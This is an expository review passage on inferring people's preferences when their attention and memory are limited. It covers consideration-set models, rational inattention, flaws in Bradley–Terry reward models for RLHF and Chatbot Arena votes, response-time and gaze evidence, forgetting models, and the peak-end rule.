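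$$\frac{\partial \ln \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right).$$

Suppose the rival has 10% of customers. A $10 rise in the current plan's premium raises the rival's share by 2 percentage points, but a $10 rise in the rival's premium raises the current plan's share by only 0.5. The difference of 1.5 points is 15% of the rival's share, so the higher current premium increased the number of people looking by about 15%, perhaps from 20% of customers to 23%. To find the level as well as the change, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as that everyone would look if their current plan became expensive enough.

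Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also cover the case where each product has its own probability of being noticed, which depends on its price or quality. They tested this version on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from changing selections of ten items from the university bookshop. More expensive items were more likely to appear on the screen. The researchers knew which items each student had seen, but did not give the model this information.

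A standard model that assumed students had seen all ten items estimated the effect of price at less than a third of its true size. More expensive items appeared more often, so students bought them more often, and the model therefore underestimated how much students minded paying more. The attention model's estimates of how price affected both students' choices and what they saw matched the true values within the margin of error. Estimates for the rarest items were imprecise. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers generated the selections using the same kind of rule that the model assumes.

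The researchers then studied Medicare Part D, the American prescription-drug insurance programme for older people. About 94% of the 79,286 people in their sample kept the plan they had the year before. People's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their current plan's premium as to rival plans' premiums, which suggests that many people weren't comparing plans. The researchers estimate that only 15% considered any plan but their own, and that those who did considered about seven plans.

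Allowing for inattention greatly changes the inferred preference. The estimated cost of switching is $1,224 if the model assumes that people considered every plan, but only $287 if it doesn't. Someone who could save $500 next year by switching should keep their plan according to the first estimate, but switch according to the second.

This method doesn't require a controlled experiment, but it does require many choices at varying prices. Its main weakness is that asymmetry can have other causes. If people resent a price rise on their own plan more than they welcome an equal price cut elsewhere, the difference will look like inattention. The method can also miss inattention altogether. If the peanut shopper notices the cheap pack 30% of the time whatever its price, her responses to price stay symmetric. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also assume that people who consider an option see all its relevant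 qualities, which isn't always true.

### Inattention or different tastes?

This comparison of price responses needs at least three options when one of them is buying nothing, so it can't be used when the only choice is whether to buy a single product. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) shows how much can then depend on whether the analyst attributes people's choices to their tastes or to their attention.

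Suppose two thirds of people buy a product at $1, one third buy it at $2, and nobody buys it at $3. The obvious explanation is that people value it differently, with values spread evenly from $0 to $3. Patel's alternative is that everyone has the same tastes, but each person ignores the product above a personal price limit. Everyone would then value it at $3 or more, and those who didn't buy it at $2 weren't considering it at that price.

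These explanations fit the sales figures equally well but give different answers about who loses when the price rises from $1 to $2.

| Group | Loss per person if tastes differ | Loss per person if attention differs |
|---|---|---|
| The third who buy at neither price | $0 | $0 |
| The third who stop buying | Between $0 and $1 | At least $2 |
| The third who keep buying | $1 | $1 |

The average loss is about $0.50 if people's tastes differ and at least $1 if their attention does. At the new price, a shopping assistant should leave the product out of the basket for those who stopped buying if their tastes explain the change, but include it if they have just stopped noticing it.

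Patel proves that the example generalizes. As long as income doesn't affect the choice, differences in attention can explain any sales data that a standard model of differing tastes can explain. If some people pay attention at every price, the price at which they stop buying is exactly what the product is worth to everyone. In the example, sales fall smoothly to zero, so the analyst can find only a minimum for that value.

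This way of measuring value relies heavily on assuming that everyone has the same tastes. Patel expects real people to differ in both tastes and attention, and acknowledges that judging one person's welfare from other people's choices is unappealing. Where possible, experiments that show the same person both options clearly would give better evidence.

### When an AI misreads the options

An AI system that chooses for someone can make similar errors about what is available. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The researcher has a list of economics journals in mind, but the AI interprets "economics" more broadly and recommends a paper from the *Annual Review of Political Science*. The AI can overlook options on the researcher's list, as an inattentive shopper might, but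 it can also add options that weren't on it.

Kops and Tsakas ask what an observer can learn about an AI's preference ranking from its recommendations, to check whether that ranking matches the user's. They first assume that if one request covers everything in another, the AI's interpretation of the first also covers everything in its interpretation of the second. For example, whatever the AI counts as economics, it also counts as social science. Suppose it recommends paper Y when asked for economics and paper X when asked for social science. It must have considered Y both times, so it ranks X above Y.

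These comparisons usually reveal only part of the AI's ranking. In one example with three options, the user ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$. The AI's recommendations show that it also ranks $x$ above $y$, but it could rank $z$ anywhere. So an AI can recommend what the user would have chosen in every test and still have different preferences, which might affect its recommendations once it interprets the options correctly.

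Kops and Tsakas show that the AI's preferences are fully identifiable under a stricter condition, which requires the AI to treat one request as part of another only when it really is. The AI may still mix up the options, as long as it does so consistently. For example, if it reads $x$ as $y$, $y$ as $z$ and $z$ as $x$, it would recommend $y$ to a user who offered it only $x$.

A developer might check that the AI always recommends something from the user's list. Kops and Tsakas prove that this alone reveals nothing about the AI's preferences, because it may have ignored everything else on the list. But the check is much more useful if the AI also meets the original condition about larger requests. When a list has only one item, the AI must recommend that item and so must have considered it. By that condition, it must also consider the item on every longer list that includes it. The AI therefore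 considers everything on every list, and ordinary revealed preference works.

These theorems apply to an AI that always gives the same answer to the same request. Kops and Tsakas leave the case where answers vary to future work. To apply the results to a language model, a developer would need to collect its recommendations from many overlapping lists and allow for different answers to the same request.

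## Allowing for limited attention when two options are compared

A rater who compares two chatbot answers has both on the screen, so both are in the consideration set, but the rater may still miss the one sentence that makes an answer wrong. Methods for inferring which options a person considered don't help much here, because they usually assume that people see everything relevant about the options they consider. Rational inattention models allow for this kind of partial attention by assuming that a person gathers only as much information as is worth the effort.

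### The cost of information

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, so that only a certain amount of what they observe can affect what they do. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied this idea to choosing one option from several. In their model, a person starts with beliefs about what each option is worth and can pay to learn more. The price is proportional to how much the information reduces their uncertainty, which the model measures by entropy,

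$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability they give to possibility $k$. Entropy is zero when they are certain and highest when every possibility seems equally likely. The cost is therefore roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions they would have to ask, and they can ask about whatever they like.

Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy leads to choices that follow a modified Boltzmann formula. For two options $a$ and $b$ with true values $v(a)$ and $v(b)$, the log odds of choosing $a$ are

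$$\ln\frac{P_0(a)}{P_0(b)} + \frac{v(a) - v(b)}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the cost of information and $P_0(a)$ is how often the person chooses $a$, averaged over all the situations they might be in. The first term is a tendency that depends on prior beliefs and the cost of information, but not on what the options are worth this time. If the options look alike beforehand, this term is zero and the ordinary Boltzmann formula remains, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$.

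Suppose a commuter knows that the bus is faster on 70% of mornings and the train on the other 30%. The faster one is worth 1 to her and the slower one 0. She can check the traffic and timetables as carefully as she likes before she leaves.

| Cost of information $\lambda$ | Takes the bus when it is faster | Takes the bus when the train is faster | Takes the bus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
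| 0.5 | 96% | 30% | 76% |
| 1 | 97% | 84% | 93% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When $\lambda$ is 1, her tendency towards the bus is ln(0.933/0.067), or about 2.63. On mornings when the train is faster, her log odds of taking the bus are 2.63 − 1 = 1.63. An analyst who applied the Bradley–Terry model to those mornings would conclude that she values the bus trip 1.63 more than the train trip, although the train trip is worth 1 more to her.

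At a cost of 1.2, she doesn't check at all and never takes the train. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that rational inattention can produce a consideration set in this way, because the person rules out some options before learning anything about them.

In this model, people choose more accurately when more is at stake, because information is then more worth gathering. Doubling the difference in value has the same effect on choices as halving the cost of information. If the faster trip were worth 2 to the commuter and information still cost 1, her choices would match those in the row for 0.5.

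### Testing whether people attend rationally

Someone who sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other may have trouble perceiving the difference, or may perceive it clearly and find the options almost equally desirable. Ordinary records of choices don't separate these two explanations. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces this problem to a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak. He recommends also recording the true state of affairs on each occasion, such as which trip was faster each morning.

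Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test of whether a person's mistakes in such data are consistent with some utility function and some cost of information. The test has two conditions. First, no other action would have done better on average across the occasions when the person chose a given action. The commuter meets this condition when $\lambda$ is 1, because the bus is faster on 73% of the mornings when she takes it, and the train is faster on 73% of the mornings when she takes the train. Second, the person could not have done better overall by swapping the attention she gave to different decisions. The commuter would fail this condition if she checked carefully before a casual outing and carelessly before a job interview, and would have done better overall the other way round.

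Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) applied this test to about 140,000 videos in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*. They treated the viewers of each of YouTube's 18 categories as a single decision-maker. The state of affairs was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action was one of six combinations of comment count (few or many) and rating (negative, neutral or positive).

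Ten categories, which contained 90% of the videos, passed the general test, in which the cost of information could take any form. The other eight failed it by small margins. Only two categories passed with the entropy-based cost. The inferred utilities imply that viewers prefer to comment on popular videos, but this result may have little to do with preference, because a video with more viewers also has more people who might comment.

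Hoiles and colleagues report that the inferred utilities predict commenting with 83% accuracy. In 15 of 18 cases, the predicted action was within two steps of the one most closely associated with that level of popularity in the test data, and in five it matched exactly. The largest possible error was five steps. The 83% figure is weak evidence, because always guessing the fourth of the six actions would have come within two steps in 17 cases. The results compare more favourably with those of a simpler model that drops the condition on attention costs. All 18 categories pass under that model, but the average squared error rises from 2.45 to 3.85.

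### Two reasons for an even split

Xing adapts rational inattention to the comparisons that developers use in RLHF. The log odds that a rater chooses the first answer in a pair are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in deliberative reward between the two answers. The attention multiplier $\beta$ is never negative and can vary between comparisons. The default term $\eta$ covers anything that favours one answer regardless of its merits, such as position, format or the rater's prior beliefs. The formula resembles Matějka and McKay's. Xing presents it as a simplification that is motivated by rational inattention but does not strictly follow from it.

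Suppose a patient asks about a medicine, and 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. At least three explanations fit this vote, since each gives log odds of 0.2.

| Explanation | Default $\eta$ | Multiplier $\beta$ | True difference $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers are correct and A is slightly clearer | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B gives a dangerous dose, but few raters check it | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
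| Raters see that the dose is dangerous, but B is much better laid out | −1.8 | 1 | 2 |

A Bradley–Terry model with $\beta$ set to 1 always implies the first explanation. A developer who trained a chatbot on the model's scores would barely penalize it for recommending dangerous doses. Xing argues that such hidden differences matter most for AI alignment, because the worst flaws in an answer may be the hardest to find.

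An even split can also mislead developers about where to collect more data. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote is most informative about the reward gap when the two answers are nearly tied. But if the multiplier is zero and there is no default, raters in effect choose at random, and their votes contain no information about the answers. A developer who asks for more votes wherever raters are most divided may therefore pay for many random votes.

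### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Variation in attention can do more than shrink the estimated gaps. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and most raters choose the better answer in every pair. Raters compare all pairs equally often, and there are no defaults.

| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Votes for the better answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
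|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Perhaps B and C have the same layout, so a step that C leaves out is obvious, while A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because, when every pair is equally common, the model ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120, while B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. B's total is higher because its advantage over C is easy to see.

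Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not correct this, though changing the proportions can. If raters compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the fit would put A first, even though no rater's judgments had changed. The learned reward depends partly on which comparisons the developer chose to collect.

### What comparisons alone can show

The votes in this example contain a warning sign. If each answer has a single score, the log odds for A over C must equal the log odds for A over B plus those for B over C. The votes give 0.4 for A over C, but 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 for the other two added together. Xing states this as a test: Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds around every cycle add up to zero,

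$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0.$$

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. The majorities rank the answers consistently, but their sizes are inconsistent, so the votes fail the test.

If every pair had the same multiplier and no default, the votes would pass the test, and the scores would be the true rewards times that multiplier. But votes can also pass when the scores are wrong. Suppose the attention multiplier is 1 for every pair, and raters give B a bonus of 1.5 for its confident tone in every comparison. The scores are then 2, 2.5 and 0, which fit the votes perfectly and rank B first. The test can therefore show that a single score per answer is not enough, but it can't confirm that the scores measure what the developer wanted.

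*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry model so that it can fit votes that favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. This should help predict what raters will choose, but it doesn't show whether they overlooked something.

The deeper problem is that the votes give one number for each pair, and the analyst wants to split it into three parts. Xing proves that any rewards and any multipliers can fit the votes if the defaults are free to vary, because the analyst can always set

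$$\eta = \ell - \beta\,\Delta.$$

This is a case of the general difficulty of separating preferences from mistakes. Ruling out defaults helps somewhat, because every majority must then favour the better answer. The votes in the example then show that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not by how much. They fit rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with the multipliers in the table, but they also fit rewards of 10, 9.9 and 0 with multipliers of 4 for A and B, 0.04 for A and C, and about 0.2 for B and C.

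### The cost of low attention

Even when an analyst knows the multiplier and there is no default, low attention makes votes much less useful. Suppose the analyst wants to know which of two answers is better and knows that the true difference is either $\delta$ or $-\delta$. To keep the probability of error to at most $\alpha$, Xing shows that the number of votes must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{4(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2 \delta^2}.$$

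With a 5% chance of error and a difference of 1, the numerator is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24.

| Attention multiplier | Lower bound on votes | Votes needed if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 324 | about 1,080 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The bound rises a hundredfold when the multiplier falls to a tenth, because the multiplier is squared, so it can be worth paying raters to take more care. If doubling the time spent on a comparison doubled the multiplier, a developer would need about a quarter as many votes and half the total rating time. Extra time may not work this well for every kind of error, and Xing leaves the effects of time, information and AI assistance for future experiments.

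### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Xing ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing split the log odds into a part that scores could explain and a cyclic part that they couldn't, then measured the cyclic part as a share of the total sum of squares. For comparison, this share is 31% in the example with three answers.

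In the Arena data the cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of that is due to chance, because the log odds from a limited number of votes never add up exactly. To find out how much, Xing simulated votes 2,000 times from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the data. The average cyclic share in the simulations was 2.5%, and the probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.008.

The votes are therefore unlikely to come from one score per model, but they depart from that pattern only slightly. After an adjustment for chance, using scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, where a fair coin toss gives one bit. The result also depends on how the analysis treats ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. When ties count as half a win for each side, the probability rises to 0.06.

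It is harder to say whether inattention causes the excess. Xing's explanation fits the fact that the excess is largest for coding questions, where checking an answer takes the most work. But the excess disappears for mathematical questions, which can also be hard to check, and there were too few votes on each topic for a firm conclusion.

Xing also warns that pooling different people and prompts can create cycles by itself. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Even if they all read every answer carefully, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The same can happen with one careful voter if each ranking applies to a different kind of prompt.

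In a much larger analysis, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found another departure from the Bradley–Terry model. Across 1.8 million Arena votes, those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, and those between different models from the same company were 1.12 times as decisive. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details where they differ. In Xing's terms, similar answers might have a higher attention multiplier, much like B and C in the example.

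Correcting for this made the predicted odds more accurate but hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, and it had little measurable benefit for newly released models. The Bradley–Terry model therefore seems good enough for ranking models by average popularity. This is less reassuring for training, because the reward model has to score individual answers and a rare hidden flaw can matter a lot.

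### Response times

Researchers can't separate attention from value using votes alone, so they have looked for other evidence, such as how long people take to decide, which rating software can easily record. Most of this work uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up in a person's mind at an average rate equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations. The person chooses when the total reaches an upper or lower limit.

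*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets these limits at ½ and −½. The choice probabilities then match the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward gap has a simple formula. If evidence builds up at an average rate of $\Delta$, the average total when the person decides is $\Delta$ times the average time taken. Scoring each choice as ½ or −½ therefore gives

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average choice score}}{\text{average response time}}.$$

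| Reward gap | Chooses the better option | Average time (in the model's units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.245 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |

When preferences are weak, choices change a lot with the size of the gap, while response times hardly change. When preferences are strong, nearly all the choices are the same, but response times still fall by almost a third as the gap grows from 4 to 6. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also reports that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong.

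Response times can also help when raters disagree. Suppose two raters value A at 1.5 more than B, and a third values B at 6 more than A. A gets about 55% of the votes, although the raters value B at 1 more than A on average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate this average difference.

These advantages depend on response times following the model. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a method in which small errors in that model don't bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that a given rater tends to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so it ranks each rater's comparisons by speed and ignores differences between raters. In simulations, it needed only 61 to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy.

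Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on MultiPref, a collection of judgments about language-model answers by 227 people, and found that response times were not a useful guide to how strong the raters' preferences were. The raters also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, which may have obscured how long the decision itself took. Agreement between raters was more useful, improving the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model, although raters can also agree because they all missed the same error.

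### Reading attention from times and gaze

Xing examines a laboratory experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel in which the true difference is known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. A given difference affected the log odds six times as much for some people as for others, so attention multipliers can vary greatly even in a simple task. Skill and eyesight also influence the size of this effect, and the formula can't separate them from attention.

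People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when their distances from it differed most. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much. It gave only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone, while the response time gave 0.035 bits.

The experiment does not fully support Xing's conclusion that response times give a developer enough information to tell a near tie from a large difference that raters failed to resolve. If the attention multiplier scales the rate at which evidence builds up, a difference of 2 with a multiplier of 0.1 gives a rate of 0.2, and so does a difference of 0.2 with a multiplier of 1. The drift-diffusion model then predicts the same choices and response times in both cases. A rater who misses a dangerous dose might also choose quickly because one answer reads better,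 which would look like a strong preference. Extreme response times are more informative. For example, someone who chooses between two long answers in five seconds can't have checked them.

Gaze gives more direct evidence of what a person took in. In the bar experiment, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, for the same true difference. That is almost as much as the increase from a one-step improvement in the bar itself, and the bars differed by at most three steps. Xing compares the effect of gaze to the default term because it favours one bar whatever its angle. But people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

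With text, a developer could check whether a rater's eyes reached the sentence that gives the dose. But a rater who read the number may still not have realised that it was dangerous.

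## Allowing for forgetting

Someone who has paid close attention to a fact can still forget it before they need it. Evans and colleagues count forgetting among the systematic errors that inverse reinforcement learning wrongly treats as random noise. Memory can distort choices when people forget facts they need in order to act, misremember past experiences when they judge them, or fail to foresee that they will forget.

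### Going back to check

Every morning, Omar locks his front door and walks to the station. On 30 mornings out of 100, he turns round at the corner and goes back to look at the door. The detour takes time and effort that he values at 3 units. Suppose an analyst assumes that Omar remembers locking up, and uses the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. The log odds of going back are ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so the analyst would infer that a visit to the doorstep is worth about 3 − 0.85 = 2.15 units to him, and an assistant using this estimate would plan routes that took him past his front door.

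Now suppose the doorstep is worth nothing to him, but on some mornings he cannot remember locking the door when he reaches the corner. He then thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unlocked. If leaving it unlocked would cost him 60, going back saves him 6 on average, and he does it 95% of the time. When he does remember, he goes back only 5% of the time, by random error. He would make the same 30 trips if he forgot on 28% of mornings. The assistant could then help by telling him that the door is locked.

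The number of trips doesn't show how often he forgets, either. He may forget more often but care less about the door.

| Explanation | Mornings when he forgets | Value of visiting the doorstep | Cost of leaving the door unlocked | Mornings when he goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He likes the doorstep | 0% | 2.15 | Any | 30% |
| He forgets sometimes and cares a lot | 28% | 0 | 60 | 30% |
| He forgets often and cares less | 50% | 0 | 32 | 30% |

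The analyst could rule out the first explanation by giving him a lock that sends him a message. He would then go back on only about 5% of mornings if he had been forgetting, but still on 30% if he liked the doorstep. To distinguish the other two explanations, the analyst could look at mornings when he is leaving for a fortnight and an unlocked door would be twice as bad for him. He would go back on about 31% of those mornings if he forgets sometimes and 51% if he forgets often. This assumes that he doesn't take more care to remember when leaving the door unlocked would be worse.

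### Estimating how fast someone forgets

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, estimate a person's rate of forgetting from their actions when the observer already knows what they want. In their model, a person acts on a belief formed from past observations, and a memory process can corrupt those observations at any later time:

$$\tilde h_t \sim f_\theta(\tilde h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}).$$

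Here $\tilde h_t$ is what the person remembers at step $t$ of everything they have seen and done, $o_t$ is the latest observation, $a_{t-1}$ is the last action, and $\theta$ is the rate of forgetting. The person infers from what they remember how likely each state of the world is. They then choose by the Boltzmann formula, valuing each action by its expected reward under that belief. Their belief can change without new evidence, as when someone forgets where they left their phone.

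Zhu and colleagues tested the model on a simulated walker in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball. The walker has to see the object, go up the hallway and turn into the arm that contains the same object. It sees only nearby squares. It earns more the sooner it reaches the correct arm, and nothing if it reaches the wrong one. At every step, the walker forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability $\theta$.

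Looking several times helps a forgetful walker. With a forgetting rate of $\theta = 0.4$, a single sighting has a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three steps. If the walker looks on five steps in a row before leaving, the chance that at least one sighting survives the next three steps rises to about 42%. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find good behaviour for each rate of forgetting, and walkers with a rate of 0.4 learned to collect extra sightings. At 0.7, the walker often forgot the object on the way up and went back to check. At 1, the walker guessed which way to turn without visiting the room.

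To work backwards from actions to $\theta$, they use a nested particle filter, which tracks many weighted guesses at once. Each guess about the rate of forgetting comes with its own set of guesses about what the walker currently remembers. After every action, the filter

1. updates each simulated memory, using the rate of forgetting that goes with it;
2. works out what someone with that memory would believe and how likely they would be to take the action the walker took;
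3. gives more weight to the rates and memories that made the action likely.

Suppose the filter gives equal weight to forgetting rates of 0.1 and 0.7, and the walker then turns back. Suppose also that the object is missing from 10% of the simulated memories at the lower rate and 70% at the higher one. If a walker turns back 90% of the time after forgetting and 5% of the time otherwise, the chance of turning back is 13.5% at the lower rate and 64.5% at the higher one, so the weight on 0.7 rises from 50% to 83%.

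In the simulations, the average error in the estimated rate was 0.0087 after 100 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90% by step 45, and most of the improvement came in the first two or three trips through the maze. Some rates were hard to tell apart at first. When the true rate was 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish it from 0.6, because both can lead to similar actions.

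Zhu and colleagues then trained an AI assistant to help the walker. The assistant knew where the goal was but had to infer the walker's memory. It could do nothing, remind the walker of the object for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one.

| Rate of forgetting | Help the assistant learned to give |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Almost none |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Many more reminders and suggested moves, with reminders often coming just before the turn |
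| 0.9 to 1 | Mostly suggested moves, because the walker would forget a reminder at once |

Real people would be harder to understand and to help. The walkers were simulations that used the same memory model as the filter, and their true rates came from the same eleven values that the filter used. The filter also had the layout of the maze. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for real people. In a longer version of the paper, *More Than Irrational* (2025), the simulated user always trusts a reminder, but a real person might not.

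For preference inference, the largest limitation is that the researchers gave the filter the reward. The experiment shows that an observer who knows someone's goal can learn how forgetful they are, but not that the observer can learn the goal and the forgetfulness together. If the reward were also unknown, a walker who kept returning to the room might be forgetful or might like it there.

### Remembered and experienced discomfort

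People also rely on memory when they judge a past experience. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. Half had the longer trial first. When they had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

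Revealed preference would imply that these students prefer 90 seconds of discomfort to 60. They reported their discomfort throughout each trial on a dial from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and it fell by 2.65 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. The long trial therefore contained all the discomfort of the short one, plus 30 seconds of milder discomfort.

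The choice makes sense if people judge an episode by its worst moment and its last, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. Averaging the discomfort ratings at those two moments gives about 8.4 for the short trial and (8.3 + 5.7)/2 = 7.0 for the long one. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief and split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

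Of the 32 students, 17 correctly said that the long trial lasted longer, so the students had not simply forgotten the durations. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that most people could recall the duration but didn't use it. On average, the students also wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Their choice therefore looks like a mistake by Bernheim's definition, and an analyst could test this by showing people their own dial readings before they choose.

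Someone might reasonably accept more pain in exchange for a better memory, but none of the students gave this or any other advantage as a reason. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone who had just finished 60 seconds would turn down a towel to stay in the water. They are less sure what a doctor should do. Patients would probably refuse the extra pain if they heard about it in advance, but would probably choose the longer version again after experiencing both.

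*Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) tested the idea on 682 outpatients. For a random half of them, doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end of the procedure. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) reports that these patients found the last moments less painful, remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to come back for another.

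Later evidence supports the rule but limits its scope. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's overall judgments and their feelings at the peak and the end. But people's average feeling over the whole episode predicted their judgments about as well as the peak and the end did, and duration had almost no effect. A rating may therefore be a fair guide to the average quality of an experience but a poor guide to the total good or bad in it.

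The effect also varies with the experience. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) gave people a desirable gift, either alone or followed by a less desirable one. If endings dominated, the second gift should have made people less satisfied, but three experiments with 988 people found no such effect. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews earlier work and notes that the influence of peaks and endings weakens after some weeks, and that people who look back on a whole day largely ignore how it ended. But *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) did find disproportionate effects of peaks and endings in the daily lives of 1,889 people, although the size of the effects depended on how the question was worded.

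### Rating long episodes

A system trained on ratings given after an experience can learn to produce good memories instead of good experiences. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives the example of a holiday-planning system that learns from customers' star ratings. Suppose one customer enjoys six days at 7 out of 10 and the last day, spent travelling home, at 3, for a total of 45. Another enjoys six days at 5 and the last at 8, for a total of 38. If both rate the holiday by the average of its best and last days, the first rates it 5 and the second 8. The system would learn to save the best for last, even if this made the rest of the holiday worse.

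The same problem can arise when people rate a machine's behaviour. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) notes that the usual methods assume a rater judges every step separately and adds up the results accurately. If the rater watches a video, later steps may count for more because they are easier to remember. The researchers looped their videos with no time limit so raters could review every part, but expected this to remove only some of the bias. Longer episodes may make the bias worse, since *Affective integration in climate change communication* cites recent evidence that peak and end effects grow with the length of a sequence.

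An early attempt to build this error into tests of reward learning came from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. One of their simulated raters is "myopic", meaning that it gives more weight to recent steps. For a clip of $H$ steps with rewards $r_t$, this rater uses the score

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t, \qquad \gamma = 0.9,$$

and prefers the clip with the higher score. The last step counts in full, the one before it counts for 90%, and so on. Clips in the walking tasks had 50 steps, so the first step counted for only 0.6% as much as the last, and the final ten steps carried about 65% of the total weight. A robot that fell over early but finished well could easily beat one that walked steadily throughout.

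Lee and colleagues compared this rater with a perfect one and with others that made different errors, such as reversing 10% of their answers at random. The learning methods often performed poorly when raters gave wrong answers. They fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the summed rewards, without information about the type of error each rater made. The benchmark tested one error at a time, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that any of its raters matches a real person. For example, the myopic rater doesn't remember the worst moment any better than other moments for being the worst.

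*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable comparisons, still defined its simulated raters in the same way. But research with real people suggested another reason why endings matter. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward and found that people's preferences still depended on how promising the situations at the start and end were. A rater may prefer a clip that ends with the robot next to its goal because they can see that it is about to succeed, even if they remember the whole clip perfectly. An analyst who treated this as forgetting and gave the ending less weight would discard useful information.

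One way to tell the difference is to show raters the clip again, or give them a written record of its steps, just before they answer. If an ending mattered only because raters had forgotten the rest, its influence should shrink.

### Failing to foresee forgetting

In the T-maze, the simulated walkers had adapted perfectly to their poor memories, but real people often don't know how much they will forget. In *Forgetting We Forget*, Ericson (2011) studied people who could receive a delayed payment only if they remembered to claim it. Their choices implied they expected at least a 75% chance of claiming it, but they did so only about half the time.

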